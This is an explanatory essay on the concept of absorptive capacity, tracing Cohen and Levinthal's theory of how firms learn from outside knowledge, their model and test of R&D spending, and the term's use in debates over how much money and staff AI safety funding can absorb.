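# Absorptive capacity: from a theory of how firms learn to a way of talking about AI safety funding

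## What does "absorptive capacity" mean, and who uses the phrase?

In management research, absorptive capacity is a firm's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and use it. *Absorptive Capacity* (Cohen and Levinthal, 1990) gave the phrase this meaning. But donors and nonprofit staff who work on the risks of artificial intelligence now use the phrase, or just the verb "absorb", for how much money or how many new people an organization or a whole field can take on and still do good work.

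Two invented cases show how much the uses differ. In the first, a battery manufacturer's rival publishes a paper on a coating that makes cells last longer, but nobody at the manufacturer knows enough electrochemistry to follow it, so the firm goes on making batteries the old way. In the second, a wealthy donor asks an adviser whether to give a billion dollars to AI safety this year, and the adviser replies that the field cannot absorb another billion. The manufacturer lacks understanding, whereas AI safety researchers may understand their subject very well but, if the adviser is right, lack enough sound projects, people to run them and people to choose between them.

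Real statements like the adviser's are fairly common. *What's wrong with grantmaking*, a 2026 post on the Effective Altruism Forum (an online discussion site), makes a strong one, claiming that no philanthropic field so young, and "with this little absorptive capacity", has ever successfully handled so large an influx of funding.

### Outside knowledge and the firm

Cohen and Levinthal's definition combines several abilities, and a firm can have some without the others. Someone at the battery company has to notice that the coating matters, someone has to understand why it works, and then the factory has to change its production line. If the company's scientists admire the paper but never get the production line changed, the firm gains nothing commercially, and commercial use is part of the definition.

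How well a firm does all this depends largely on its prior related knowledge, meaning what it already knows that is relevant to the new knowledge. This includes basic skills and a shared technical language as well as familiarity with the latest results in a field.

Firms acquire much of this knowledge through research and development (R&D), the work they pay for to discover new things and turn them into products or production methods. Firms usually spend on R&D to invent something, but Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that they also do it to learn from competitors and from university and government laboratories. Firms also gain knowledge by running factories, which helps them recognize which new manufacturing methods would suit them, and some send staff away for advanced technical training.

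Economists call the rival's paper a spillover if it gives others valuable knowledge. Suppose the rival has already used the coating to win the whole market for long-life batteries, leaving no customers for a latecomer. Other firms can still read the paper and learn just as much from it, but Cohen and Levinthal would no longer count it as a spillover, because the knowledge has lost its value to those firms. Patents and secrecy also reduce spillovers, since they keep useful knowledge with the firm that paid for it.

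Many management scholars took up the concept. According to *Microfoundations of Internal and External Absorptive Capacity Routines*, more than 10,000 papers, chapters and books cited it in the 20 years after its introduction, in areas from strategic management to economics. Nearly all of that literature uses the phrase for a firm's capacity to absorb knowledge.

### AI safety and its funders

AI safety is the work of finding out how advanced AI systems could cause serious harm, and of preventing it. Some of the work is technical, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, and some concerns law and policy. The field consists of safety teams at the companies that build the most capable models, such as Anthropic and OpenAI, independent nonprofits such as the testing organization METR, and research groups at universities. The companies can pay for their own safety teams, so claims about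 how much donor money "AI safety" can absorb are usually about the nonprofits and the academics.

Many of the donors have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members use evidence and calculation to try to work out where a donation or a career does the most good. Its favored causes include global health, animal welfare and AI safety. According to Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?*, Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded two of the movement's main funding organizations, now works at Anthropic, although the company's most prominent founders have distanced themselves from the movement.

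Donors with large fortunes rarely read every proposal themselves. They rely on grantmakers: people, or organizations, that decide which projects receive a donor's money. The biggest in AI safety is Coefficient Giving, which went by the name Open Philanthropy until November 2025 and draws most of its money from the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. (It is also the main funder of Transformer, a news publication about AI.)

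*AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a 2026 recruitment post by a member of Coefficient Giving's staff, describes what grantmakers there do. They assess the proposals that reach them and renew earlier grants, often aiming to make the best recipients much larger. They also look for work that nobody is doing, recruit a founder to do it and help the new project start. Starting projects this way takes far more staff time per dollar granted. A new grantmaker would probably direct more than $30 million in the first year, and when Coefficient Giving hires one fewer, "those millions will just sit in an account for another year".

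That is close to what the adviser told the donor, except that the shortage in the recruitment post is on the giving side. A laboratory or nonprofit might be ready to spend the money and still not receive it, because nobody has had time to examine its plans. When someone says the field cannot absorb more money, it is often unclear whether the limit is the recipients or the people who choose them.

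### Knowledge, capital and people

The phrase has three senses, which differ in what an organization takes in.

| What is absorbed | What absorptive capacity means | What tends to limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | An organization's ability to recognize the value of outside knowledge, take it in and apply it | What its people already know |
| Capital | The amount of investment or aid that a country, organization or field can use at an acceptable rate of return | Skilled staff, managers and sound projects |
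| People | The number of newcomers an organization can train, supervise and put to useful work | Experienced staff with time to manage them |

Development economists were using the phrase in its capital sense well before 1990, and they still talk this way. In July 2026, staff of the Center for Global Development's *Putting the AI Windfall to Work* project reported that people around San Francisco kept asking them, "Which organizations can absorb this amount of money?"

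Many firms can use the same published paper, but a dollar that goes to one nonprofit cannot go to another. A funder therefore has to compare uses, and "can absorb" means little until somebody says how good a use has to be. In an exchange beneath *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, one commenter doubted that money was sitting idle for want of grantmakers, and named five organizations, including METR, that could absorb an extra $10 million and probably do more good than harm with it. The Coefficient Giving grantmaker replied that doing more good than harm was not enough, because an organization could spend more in ways that do some good and still fall below the return that Coefficient Giving requires of its next dollar. The grantmaker also gave reasons unrelated to returns, namely that some recipients want a wider range of funders and others were waiting in the queue.

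So the two could agree on every fact about METR and disagree about whether it could absorb the money. Ransohoff (2026), an executive at the payments company Stripe, uses the word in both senses in a widely read essay, *The third wave of American philanthropy*. Ransohoff writes that American philanthropy, which already hands out about $600 billion a year, "can likely absorb another $50B without much trouble", but a little later that the country is "orders of magnitude off" from having the great organizations it needs to absorb the coming money. Both statements can be true, but only if "absorb" means receive and spend in the first and spend on something excellent in the second.

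Nick Allardice, the chief executive of GiveDirectly, a charity that sends cash to poor households, separates these meanings in *The Absorption Problem* (2026). Allardice argues that whether something can absorb money is a different question from whether more money will help. A museum endowment can take in any sum indefinitely and achieve little with it, while a charity that distributes malaria bednets does a great deal of good with each dollar but runs out of suitable places and seasons to distribute them. On this view, ease of absorption is not evidence of impact and may even be a warning sign. Allardice acknowledges having an interest in the matter, since cash transfers are among the few programs that could plausibly grow very large.

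Some limits come from the recipient's own rules. METR told Transformer that it does not accept money from AI companies or their executives, so that it can stay impartial about the systems it tests. More staff or better projects would not change that policy.

People are harder to separate from money, because each so often limits the other. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Constraints on effective altruism* compares two organizations with ten staff each. One has $5 million a year and has been trying to hire for twelve months without finding anyone suitable. The other has less than $1 million, which barely covers its costs, and has had to turn away good applicants. Effective altruists call the richer organization talent constrained and the poorer one funding constrained. A large grant would transform the poorer organization but do almost nothing for the richer one, at least until it found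 someone to hire.

The comparison leaves out a third situation, in which an organization has money and willing applicants but cannot grow because nobody has time to supervise new hires. Coefficient Giving is partly in this position. Its grantmaker explained in the same comment thread that recent graduates often do well in the job, but that the organization can hire only so many of them before it needs more experienced managers. A commenter on *80,000 Hours says we need more people*, a forum discussion of why good candidates struggle to find work in the field, pointed out that "we need more people" can be true of a cause while "we can't absorb more people" is true of the organizations that serve it. An applicant who hears both messages may reasonably conclude that somebody is being dishonest, when the organizations are actually short of managers.

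### Why the matter is practical in late 2026

Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, went public in November 2026. Pollard (2026), in *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, reported that the company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity, a promise worth $112 billion at the offering price. Many employees plan to give too. The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, owns about a quarter of OpenAI. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the two companies' stock market listings to create the world's largest charitable organizations.

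Little of this money is available yet. Sataua (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s founders’ 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion* that many Anthropic employees cannot sell or donate most of their shares until the spring of 2027, and that the company's filing describes the founders' pledge as voluntary and revocable. Much of the money that does arrive will go to causes other than AI safety.

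Even so, donors are deciding now how quickly to give, and their beliefs about absorption affect the decision. A donor who thinks the field is full may leave the money invested, pay for training and management first, or choose another cause. Chuzeville's *AI safety philanthropic capital* (2026) models a scenario in which donors want to give AI safety $6.84 billion in 2028 and the field can responsibly use $0.92 billion of it. Donors hold the rest for later, release it in stages or use it to build capacity. A donor who took these figures at face value would hold back most of a gift, but the model is explicitly not a forecast, and the gap depends heavily on Chuzeville's assumptions about the field.

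Others in philanthropy think the worry is overdone. An article in Fortune (2026) cites the writer and donor MacKenzie Scott, who has given more than $26 billion since 2019 in large, unconditional gifts. A three-year study by the Center for Effective Philanthropy found that 90% of the recipients reported stronger finances. This is good evidence that established charities can cope with sudden wealth, but weaker evidence about AI safety, where many of the organizations donors want to fund do not exist yet. Coefficient Giving has called efforts to reduce AI risks "profoundly underfunded", while its staff describe money waiting for someone to direct it. Both can be true, because a field can need far more money than it gets and still be unable to use much more of it this year.

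When funders say that AI safety cannot absorb more money, they may be extending Cohen and Levinthal's concept to funding or using a separate idea with the same name. The difference matters in practice because it bears on what the funders' version leaves out.

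## Why did Cohen and Levinthal think a firm needs knowledge to gain knowledge?

Cohen and Levinthal start from a suggestion by the organization theorists James March and Herbert Simon that most innovations come from borrowing rather than invention, and try to explain what makes a firm good at borrowing. To show why prior related knowledge matters so much, they begin with the psychology of individual memory and then extend the argument to organizations, where learning also depends on how people communicate.

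### How a person learns

Cohen and Levinthal adopt an account of memory in which people store something new by linking it to concepts they already have. Someone with many well-connected concepts has more to link it to, and will recall and use it more easily later. Hearing an unfamiliar word many times is not enough to learn it, because the listener first needs the ideas that the word labels. People can also take in a fact without being able to use it. An engineer at the battery manufacturer described earlier could memorize the recipe for the rival's coating and still not know which of the company's own cells it would suit.

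As one example, Cohen and Levinthal cite a study in which Anderson, Farrell and Sauers compared students learning LISP as their first programming language with students who had already learned Pascal. The Pascal students learned LISP much more effectively, partly because they better understood what various programming concepts meant.

Psychologists disagreed about why earlier learning helps. One view was that people who have learned several similar things get better at learning itself. William Estes suspected that they might just know more, and so have less left to learn. Cohen and Levinthal's argument holds either way, since prior knowledge helps in both cases, but the answer would matter to a firm entering an unfamiliar field. A general skill at learning would still be useful there, whereas facts about batteries might not be.

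If this account is right, learning is cumulative and is easiest when the subject is close to what a person already knows, so expertise changes only gradually. Learning also takes sustained effort. Experiments by the psychologist Harry Harlow suggested that when learners stop practicing one type of problem before mastering it, little carries over to the next type. A varied background also helps, at least when nobody can tell which field the next useful idea will come from, because new information is then more likely to relate to something the person knows. Cohen and Levinthal think that much the same conditions favor invention, since people solve new problems largely by combining things they know.

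Later research supports only part of this. Simonsmeier, Flaig and colleagues (2021), in *Domain-specific prior knowledge and learning*, combined 493 studies with about 126,000 participants. People who knew more about a subject before a period of learning also tended to know more afterwards, with an average correlation of 0.53 (1 would mean that the ranking and spacing of the learners stayed exactly the same). But the correlation would also be high if nobody had learned anything, because those who started ahead would still be ahead. So they looked separately at how much people gained, measured as a share of what each person still had to learn:

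normalized gain = (score after − score before) / (maximum score − score before)

A student who goes from 40% to 70% on a test has a normalized gain of one half. The correlation between prior knowledge and this gain averaged −0.06, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The results also varied so much that a new study could plausibly find anything from −0.69 to 0.62.

This is awkward for Cohen and Levinthal, whose argument about firms over time depends on knowledge acquired in one period making it easier to acquire more in the next. If people who know more do not generally learn faster, a firm with a head start will keep its lead but need not extend it.

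The finding has limits, though. Most of the learners were young (about 11 on average), and their teachers had presumably chosen material their classes could follow. An engineer who has never studied chemistry and opens a paper on electrochemistry has no such help. The average result counts against the idea that more prior knowledge is always better but leaves open whether some minimum is necessary, and Simonsmeier and colleagues call for experiments on such thresholds. Where the teaching included written instruction, people who knew more tended to gain more (a correlation of 0.22), and engineers often get outside knowledge from written sources.

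Individual studies have also had mixed results. In *Prior Knowledge and Integrated Metacognitive Support in Hypermedia Learning*, learners who began with more knowledge scored higher at the end but did not make larger proportional gains. In *Learning clinical reasoning*, students practised diagnosis on simulated patients. Those with high prior knowledge raised their average score for diagnostic strategy from 61% to 66%, while those with low prior knowledge stayed at 60%.

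Brod (2021), in *Toward an understanding of when prior knowledge helps or hinders learning*, offers a reason for the mixed results. Prior knowledge helps reliably only if the learner calls it to mind, it is relevant to the task and it agrees with the new material. In one experiment that Brod cites, people read an obscure description of washing clothes. Presumably all of them knew how to wash clothes, but those who were told the topic beforehand understood and remembered the passage much better. Knowledge that conflicts with the new material mostly hinders learning. For example, someone who has always thought of whales as fish can easily learn that they live in the Arctic Ocean, but will find it harder to learn that they are mammals.

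Something similar may happen in programming. Scholtz and Wiedenbeck (1992), in *An Analysis of Novice Programmers Learning a Second Language*, watched novices who knew some Pascal learn another language. When the new language was less like Pascal, those who made new plans for their programs tended to do better than those who reused old ones. So the lesson of the LISP example has limits. A battery engineer's experience with liquid chemicals might help them understand a new liquid but mislead them about a solid, and they might not be able to tell which was happening.

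### From the employees to the firm

Cohen and Levinthal thought a firm's absorptive capacity depends on how its people communicate and how expertise is spread among them, as well as on what each person knows. A firm can learn badly even if many of its employees learn well. The person who reads about a new coating, for example, is seldom the person who runs the production line, so the knowledge has to pass between them, perhaps through several departments.

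When most of a firm's staff have very different expertise from the outsiders who could help them, a few people tend to follow outside work and explain it to their colleagues. Organizational researchers call these people gatekeepers. If the outside work is close to what the staff already do, they can follow it themselves, though a gatekeeper may still save them time.

Relying on a few gatekeepers can fail in two ways. In a field that changes quickly and unpredictably, it may be unclear who in the firm could use a piece of news. A gatekeeper who works with the product designers may pass over a result that only the people in purchasing would recognize as important. Cohen and Levinthal recommend that in such conditions a firm expose a fairly broad range of its people to outside information. Gatekeepers are also of little use if their colleagues lack the background to follow their explanations,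 so the whole group needs some relevant knowledge. If the battery manufacturer hired one excellent electrochemist and changed nothing else, the electrochemist would understand the rival's paper but might have nobody at the firm to discuss it with.

Some of the knowledge a firm needs is about people. Employees have to know which colleague understands a problem, who could help with it and who could use a new finding. They need similar knowledge about outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal cite Eric von Hippel's research showing how important close relationships with buyers and suppliers are to innovation. An engineer who cannot judge the coating but knows whom to ask can rely on that person's judgment.

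Cohen and Levinthal also find support in how some Japanese companies organized research. These companies moved research staff through marketing and manufacturing, often for several years at a time, which gave the departments shared knowledge and each researcher a wider background. Clark and Fujimoto's research on product development also supported this view. They found that development went faster when departments overlapped their work and stayed in direct contact, while a department that handed a finished design to the next was likely to run into more trouble.

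### Shared language and its cost

Rotation of this kind serves two aims that normally conflict. People who share training and vocabulary can explain things to each other quickly, but if everybody in a firm knows the same things, nobody is likely to understand an idea from elsewhere. Cohen and Levinthal conclude that people in a group should share enough knowledge to talk to each other, while each still knows things the others do not.

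Becoming more efficient tends to upset this balance. A firm that makes one product for years gets better at making it, which economists call learning by doing. But this practice adds little to the variety of what its people know, and may even reduce it as they forget skills they no longer use. So in a fast-changing industry, a firm can get worse at learning anything else even as it improves at its current work.

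At the extreme, a group's private language and expertise become so specialized that the group no longer takes in outside ideas. Cohen and Levinthal use this to explain the not-invented-here syndrome, in which a group resists ideas because they come from outside. They draw on Katz and Allen's study of 50 project groups in a large research laboratory. In *An Empirical Test of the Not Invented Here (NIH) Syndrome* (1980), Katz and Allen describe folklore among engineers that a group whose membership stays the same for years may come to believe it has a monopoly on knowledge in its specialty. In the published version, *Investigating the Not Invented Here (NIH) syndrome* (1982), performance rose until a group's tenure reached about a year and a half, then held steady for a time, and had declined noticeably by five years. The best explanation for the decline was a marked fall in communication.

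The fall in communication with outsiders fits Cohen and Levinthal's account. But members of long-standing groups also talked less to each other, even though a shared language should have made talking easier. They may have needed fewer conversations because they understood each other well, but they may also have grown bored or set in their ways.

Others treat the syndrome mainly as a matter of attitude. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Beating 'Not Invented Here' Syndrome* cites a survey of 565 innovation projects in which only 16% were entirely free of it, and attributes the most stubborn cases to employees who lack motivation and hold strong negative attitudes toward outside knowledge. A group that cannot understand outside ideas needs new members or wider training. If it understands them but resists them, a manager may do better to change how the firm evaluates people, for example by making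 openness to outside ideas one of their objectives. Katz and Allen's results are compatible with either explanation.

### How a firm gets locked out

Cohen and Levinthal use this argument to explain path dependence, in which a firm's early choices constrain its later ones. One cause is that absorptive capacity is cumulative, so a firm that builds some now can build more at lower cost later. The other is that absorptive capacity affects what the firm expects. People who know a field can judge whether an intermediate result, such as a laboratory prototype, is likely to lead to something valuable, and their judgment affects whether the firm keeps investing.

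When a firm stops investing in a fast-moving field, its managers no longer recognize the results that should persuade them to start again, and meanwhile the cost of catching up rises. Cohen and Levinthal call the outcome lockout. In the worst case, the firm never again uses new knowledge in that field, however valuable that knowledge becomes.

An invented example shows how the two causes work together. Northern and Southern make conventional batteries in different countries and do not compete. Each has a small team that studies solid-state batteries, which use a solid in place of the usual liquid. Both firms think the technology has a 10% chance of working. If it works, it will bring each firm $60 million. Developing it would cost $10 million for a firm that has kept up with the field. The expected return is 10% of $60 million, or $6 million, which is less than the cost, so neither firm develops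 it yet. Northern keeps its team anyway, and Southern closes its own.

Over the next five years, university laboratories carry out two important experiments, and both succeed. Someone who knows the field would give each experiment an 80% chance of success if the technology is going to work, and a 20% chance if it is not. Each success therefore multiplies the odds in favor by four. Northern's team started with odds of 1 to 9, which become 4 to 9 and then 16 to 9, a chance of 64%. Nobody at Southern can tell these two experiments from the hundreds of others reported in the same period, so its managers still put the chance at 10%. Southern has also missed five years of research, and assembling a team that could catch up would cost an extra $30 million.

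| Firm | Chance of success it believes in | Expected return | Cost | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Northern | 64% | $38.4 million | $10 million | Develop |
| Southern | 10% | $6 million | $40 million | Stay out |
| Southern, if catching up were free | 10% | $6 million | $10 million | Stay out |
| Southern, if an adviser corrected its beliefs | 64% | $38.4 million | $40 million | Stay out |

With these numbers, either cause alone is enough to keep Southern out. Even if an adviser convinced its managers, correctly, that the technology would probably work, they would still be right to refuse.

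Southern's managers may not have made a mistake at the start, either. Before the experiments, there was only a 10% chance that both would succeed. If they did, the team would open up an expected profit of $28.4 million; otherwise, the firm would not go ahead. The team was therefore worth about $2.8 million in advance. If it cost $1 million a year, Southern was right to close it and Northern was lucky. If it cost $400,000 a year, or $2 million in all, Southern should have kept it. Cohen and Levinthal make the same point about the not-invented-here syndrome, which they think is sometimes a case of lockout. A firm that rejects a good idea because it is too far from anything its people know may look foolish in retrospect, even though each of its earlier decisions was reasonable.

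But to calculate what the team was worth, Southern's managers would have needed to know how much the experiments were likely to reveal, and only someone who knew the field could have told them. A manager without this knowledge might reason that a technology with an expected return of $6 million and a cost of $10 million is not worth developing, so a team that studies it is worth nothing. Cohen and Levinthal call it an irony that a firm must already have some absorptive capacity to value it properly.

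Cohen and Levinthal expect firms to have the most trouble learning about fields far from their present business. A firm that works on batteries learns to follow battery research as a byproduct of that work. To follow research in an unrelated field, it has to pay people specifically to learn, at the expense of current output, and it may not occur to anyone to do so.

A firm's ambitions can reinforce the pattern. Cohen and Levinthal suggest that firms with a lot of expertise, such as Hewlett-Packard and Sony at the time, set their goals by what new technology makes possible, and so keep doing research and noticing opportunities. Firms with little expertise look for something new only when profits or market share disappoint them. Both kinds can coexist for a long time, but only in industries where competition is mild. In semiconductors, only firms that pursued new technology aggressively seemed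 to survive.

The evidence for lockout in the 1990 paper consists mainly of illustrations. Several manufacturers left the calculator industry when electronic calculators replaced electromechanical ones. Robert Reich worried in 1987 that Monsanto could not easily return to a type of silicon manufacturing it had given up, because "once off the technological escalator it's difficult to get back on." Neither example establishes that lockout happened, because the calculator makers may have understood electronics well enough but faced cheaper competitors, and Reich was making a prediction.

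Cohen and Levinthal took the point about expectations further in *Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm* (1994). They argue that absorptive capacity helps a firm predict technological advances more accurately, as well as use outside knowledge. In their mathematical model, firms decide only how much to invest in this capacity. They start with a firm that has no competitors, to show how past investment and uncertainty affect its choices, and then add the possibility that another firm enters the market.

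Joglekar, Bohl and Hamburg (1997), in *Comments on “Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm”*, praised the concept of absorptive capacity but objected that Cohen and Levinthal's model leaves out a firm's ability to defend itself against an outside technology. They also thought the model inconsistent, because the way the firm maximizes profit did not seem to match how cleverly it estimates probabilities. In *Reply to “Comments on ‘Fortune Favors the Prepared Firm’”*, Cohen and Levinthal conceded that some of their notation could have been clearer. They defended modeling a single firm as a way to capture path dependence, and pointed out that their critics never showed how a different treatment of probabilities would change the results.

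That is a fair argument that lockout could happen to a sensible firm. The model still seems to omit an important benefit, since a firm that understands a threatening technology can prepare for it even if it never adopts it. Including this benefit would probably make absorptive capacity worth more, and closing a team like Southern's harder to justify. A model of this kind can't be used to estimate how often firms actually get locked out.

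### Do organizations learn as people do?

Studies of memory concern individuals, so Cohen and Levinthal need a further argument to apply them to firms. But their discussion of gatekeepers, project groups and contact between departments draws on research in laboratories and companies, so it does not depend on the analogy between individuals and firms. It gives good reason to think that a firm's capacity differs from the sum of its employees' capacities.

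Cohen and Levinthal give less support for the claim that a firm's capacity is cumulative. They infer it mostly from how individuals learn, reasoning that an organization's capacity builds on those of its members. But unlike a person, who cannot swap one memory for another, a firm can replace its members. Southern's five missing years would be a smaller obstacle if it could hire someone who had spent those years at Northern. They reply that newcomers need time to learn how a firm works, which weakens the objection but does not refute it. A firm can also lose knowledge in ways that a person usually does not. If Northern's team resigned together, the firm would know nearly as little as Southern within a month, despite having invested all along.

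Their point about expectations also fits people better than firms. Someone who does not understand a field has few ways to judge its prospects alone, but a firm's managers can watch what other companies spend and whom they hire, and act on these signs without understanding the science. In the example, Southern could take Northern's decision to spend $10 million as a sign that the field is promising. Ignorance is therefore less likely to cause lockout where firms invest publicly, although managers still need some expertise to decide which rival or adviser to believe. The cost of catching up remains either way. Cohen and Levinthal's data on what American manufacturers spent on R&D are only indirect evidence of how much all this matters among real firms.

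## How did Cohen and Levinthal model and test the idea?

Cohen and Levinthal applied their idea to how spillovers affect research, a question that most economists considered settled. A firm pays the full cost of a discovery, but rivals can use the discovery too once it is public. The more knowledge leaks out, the less a firm gains from research and the less research it should do. Richard Nelson and Kenneth Arrow made this argument around 1960. Aghion and Jaravel (2015), in *Knowledge Spillovers, Innovation and Growth*, describe it as the traditional reason for policies such as tax credits for R&D.

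Semiconductor firms spent heavily on research even though they leaked a lot of knowledge, which perplexed the economist Michael Spence in 1984. In a 1971 study of the industry, John Tilton had already offered part of the explanation by suggesting that firms ran laboratories partly to keep up with the field and to use technology that others had developed.

The traditional argument assumes that anyone nearby can use public knowledge for free. Arrow knew that using other people's knowledge has a cost, but thought it was usually small compared with the cost of discovery. *Mapping the Two Faces of R&D* (Griffith, Redding and Van Reenen, 2000) recounts his example of a case where the cost was large. When Britain gave the United States its plans for the jet engine during the Second World War, the Americans needed ten months just to redraw them to their own conventions.

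In their 1989 paper, Cohen and Levinthal argued that when copying is cheap, it is because the copiers have already done a lot of their own research. An engineer may need only a week to take apart a rival's product and see how it works, but years to learn what to look for.

### The equation

In the 1989 model, a firm gains knowledge from its own research and from a fraction of what others make public. For a firm called i, the equation is:

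zᵢ = Mᵢ + γᵢ(θΣMⱼ + T)

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
| zᵢ | The new knowledge firm i gains | 20 |
| Mᵢ | Firm i's own research | 10 |
| ΣMⱼ | The research of all its rivals, added together | 40 (four rivals with 10 each) |
| θ (theta) | The share of rivals' research that spills out, from 0 to 1 | 0.5 |
| T | Knowledge from outside the industry, such as university research | 20 |
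| γᵢ (gamma) | Firm i's absorptive capacity, the fraction of outside knowledge it can use, from 0 to 1 | 0.25 |

The part in brackets is the pool of outside knowledge. Here it is 20 (half of 40) plus another 20, or 40 in total. The firm can use a quarter of the pool, or 10, which it adds to the 10 from its own research to get 20. Another firm that also does 10 units of research but has a γ of 0.05 gets 2 from the pool, for a total of 12.

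Now suppose that universities publish enough new work to double the pool to 80. The first firm's total rises by 10, from 20 to 30, and the second's by only 2, from 12 to 14. If the two firms compete, the second may even lose profit, because its rival has gained so much more knowledge.

A firm's γ rises with its own research, though each additional unit raises it by less than the one before. A firm that does no research absorbs nothing from its competitors, so it cannot benefit from their discoveries without doing research of its own. The formal model counts only current research, but Cohen and Levinthal think a firm builds up γ over years, so two firms with the same research budget today can have very different values of γ.

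The fraction also depends on how hard the outside knowledge is to learn, which Cohen and Levinthal call β (beta). When β is higher, a firm with a given amount of research absorbs less, but an additional unit of research increases what it absorbs by more. When β is zero, every firm can use the whole pool without effort, as in the traditional argument. Knowledge is likely to be harder to learn if it is complex, changes quickly or builds on many earlier findings. It is also harder if the people who produced it did not have the firm's problems in mind.

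In the model, firms do more research when learning is harder, because research then does more to improve a firm's ability to learn and rivals are less able to use the knowledge the firm leaks.

### Why spillovers can encourage research

Suppose that one more unit of research would raise the first firm's γ from 0.25 to 0.26. The firm gains the unit itself, plus another hundredth of the pool. If the pool is 40, that is 0.4 units, and if the pool is larger, it is more. But part of the new research also leaks to the firm's rivals, who become stronger competitors. The firm's return on one more unit of research is therefore:

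R = a[1 + g(θΣMⱼ + T)] − bθΣγⱼ

Here a is the profit the firm makes from one more unit of its own knowledge, b is the profit it loses when a rival gains a unit, and g is how much one more unit of research raises the firm's γ (0.01 in the example). Σγⱼ is the sum of the rivals' absorptive capacities. Cohen and Levinthal write a, b and g as derivatives, but the equation is the same. A firm keeps adding research until R falls to the cost of another unit.

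Spillovers, θ, appear in both halves of the equation. They increase what the firm can learn and what its rivals can learn from it. Suppose a is $1, each of the four rivals also has a γ of 0.25, and θ rises from 0.5 to 1, increasing the pool from 40 to 60.

| | Half of research spills out | All of it spills out |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from one more unit of research | $1.40 | $1.60 |
| Loss to rivals if b is $0.10 | $0.05 | $0.10 |
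| **Return if b is $0.10** | **$1.35** | **$1.50** |
| Loss to rivals if b is $0.60 | $0.30 | $0.60 |
| **Return if b is $0.60** | **$1.10** | **$1.00** |

More spillovers make research more attractive when rivals' knowledge does the firm little harm, and less attractive, as Nelson and Arrow expected, when it does a lot. If all firms are alike, each doing M units of research and absorbing the fraction γ, spillovers encourage research whenever agM is greater than bγ. In the example, that happens when b is below $0.40. If a firm's own research did nothing for its ability to learn, g would be zero and spillovers would only discourage research.

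This condition ignores diminishing returns to knowledge. Cohen and Levinthal made the same simplification, then used numerical analysis to check that their reasoning held without it. In a more detailed version of the model, they found that spillovers are more likely to encourage research in industries with many competitors or price-sensitive customers, where one rival's progress harms a firm less.

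In Cohen and Levinthal's model, spillovers can still discourage research overall, but less than economists had thought. Rivals can use only a fraction of the knowledge that leaks, and that fraction shrinks if they cut their own research in response to spillovers.

### The test on American manufacturers

To test the model, Cohen and Levinthal combined two sets of data. The Federal Trade Commission had collected sales and R&D figures for the business units of large manufacturers, and Richard Levin and colleagues had surveyed R&D lab managers about how their industries used science and protected inventions. The combined sample covered 1,719 business units from 318 firms in 151 lines of business. Cohen and Levinthal tried to explain how much each unit spent on R&D from 1975 to 1977, as a percentage of its sales. The average was 1.8%, and about a quarter of the units did no R&D.

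The survey didn't measure how hard it was to learn in each industry, so Cohen and Levinthal used managers' ratings, from one to seven, of how relevant eleven sciences were to their line of business. They reasoned that basic sciences such as physics are harder for a firm to use than applied ones such as metallurgy, because basic researchers seldom have a manufacturer's needs in mind. If so, firms should do more research of their own when basic sciences are more relevant to their business, and the relevance of applied sciences should have a smaller effect.

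The data supported this. In the 1990 paper, Cohen and Levinthal estimated one common effect for all the basic sciences and another for all the applied ones. When a basic science scored one point higher on relevance, R&D spending was higher by 0.189% of sales. When an applied science scored one point higher, spending was lower by 0.080% of sales. For a unit with sales of $300 million, about the average among those that did research, that is roughly $570,000 more a year for a basic science and $240,000 less for an applied one. The corresponding coefficients from a simpler equation in the 1989 paper were 0.130 and −0.049. In both papers, the difference between the basic and applied effects was too large to attribute to chance.

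Two of the eleven sciences did not fit at first. Computer science, an applied field, looked more like a basic one, which Cohen and Levinthal attributed to how quickly it was advancing. Geology, which the survey classed as basic, looked applied. They argued that it should count as applied because mining and oil companies use it so heavily, and it is counted that way in the coefficients above. Both explanations are reasonable, but Cohen and Levinthal offered them in the 1989 paper after seeing the results, so the sciences are a weaker test than the coefficients alone suggest.

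Cohen and Levinthal also made a second comparison, which did not depend on how they classified the sciences. Managers had rated the importance of several outside sources of knowledge, and Cohen and Levinthal ranked four of these by how hard their knowledge would be for a firm to use. They expected universities, the hardest, to have the most positive effect on R&D, followed by government laboratories, suppliers of materials and suppliers of equipment. The estimates followed that order. In one set from 1989 they were 0.245, 0.170, −0.198 and −0.462, although the difference between universities and government laboratories could have been due to chance. Firms seem to do less research themselves when suppliers provide knowledge that is ready to use.

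These results have other possible explanations. Research may be more productive in industries close to basic science, and firms there would then do more of it even if they learned nothing from outsiders. Cohen and Levinthal replied that nobody had shown this, and that it would not necessarily produce the ranking they found. Cause and effect might also run the other way. A manager with a large laboratory of physicists is probably more likely to call physics relevant than a manager with little or no laboratory, regardless of why the first firm built one.

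To measure spillovers, Cohen and Levinthal used the managers' ratings of how well firms could protect their inventions, for example through patents, secrecy or getting to market first. Strong protection means few spillovers. Across the whole sample, units in industries with stronger protection generally did more R&D, which fits the traditional view. But protection made less difference in industries where basic science mattered more than applied science, as the model predicts. It also made less difference where there were more competitors.

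Cohen and Levinthal then looked separately at the four broad industries for which they had enough data. In chemicals and in electrical equipment, which includes semiconductors, firms did more R&D where spillovers were greater, after allowing for differences in demand and scientific opportunity. The result was statistically significant under two of their three methods and narrowly missed significance under the third. They called it suggestive rather than a direct test of the model. Another possible explanation is that copying is expensive in these industries and companies record the cost as R&D. Cohen and Levinthal answered that copying costs less for firms that have already invested in learning, so this explanation is largely a version of their own.

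Cohen and Levinthal observed how much firms spent on R&D and found that spending varied roughly as it should if firms did research partly to learn. This is good evidence that something like absorptive capacity affects what firms spend. But their data contain no measure of absorptive capacity itself (γ) and don't show whether firms that spent more on R&D went on to understand or use more outside knowledge. The results therefore cannot show how much capacity any firm had or how much good it did.

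### Leahy and Neary's more general model

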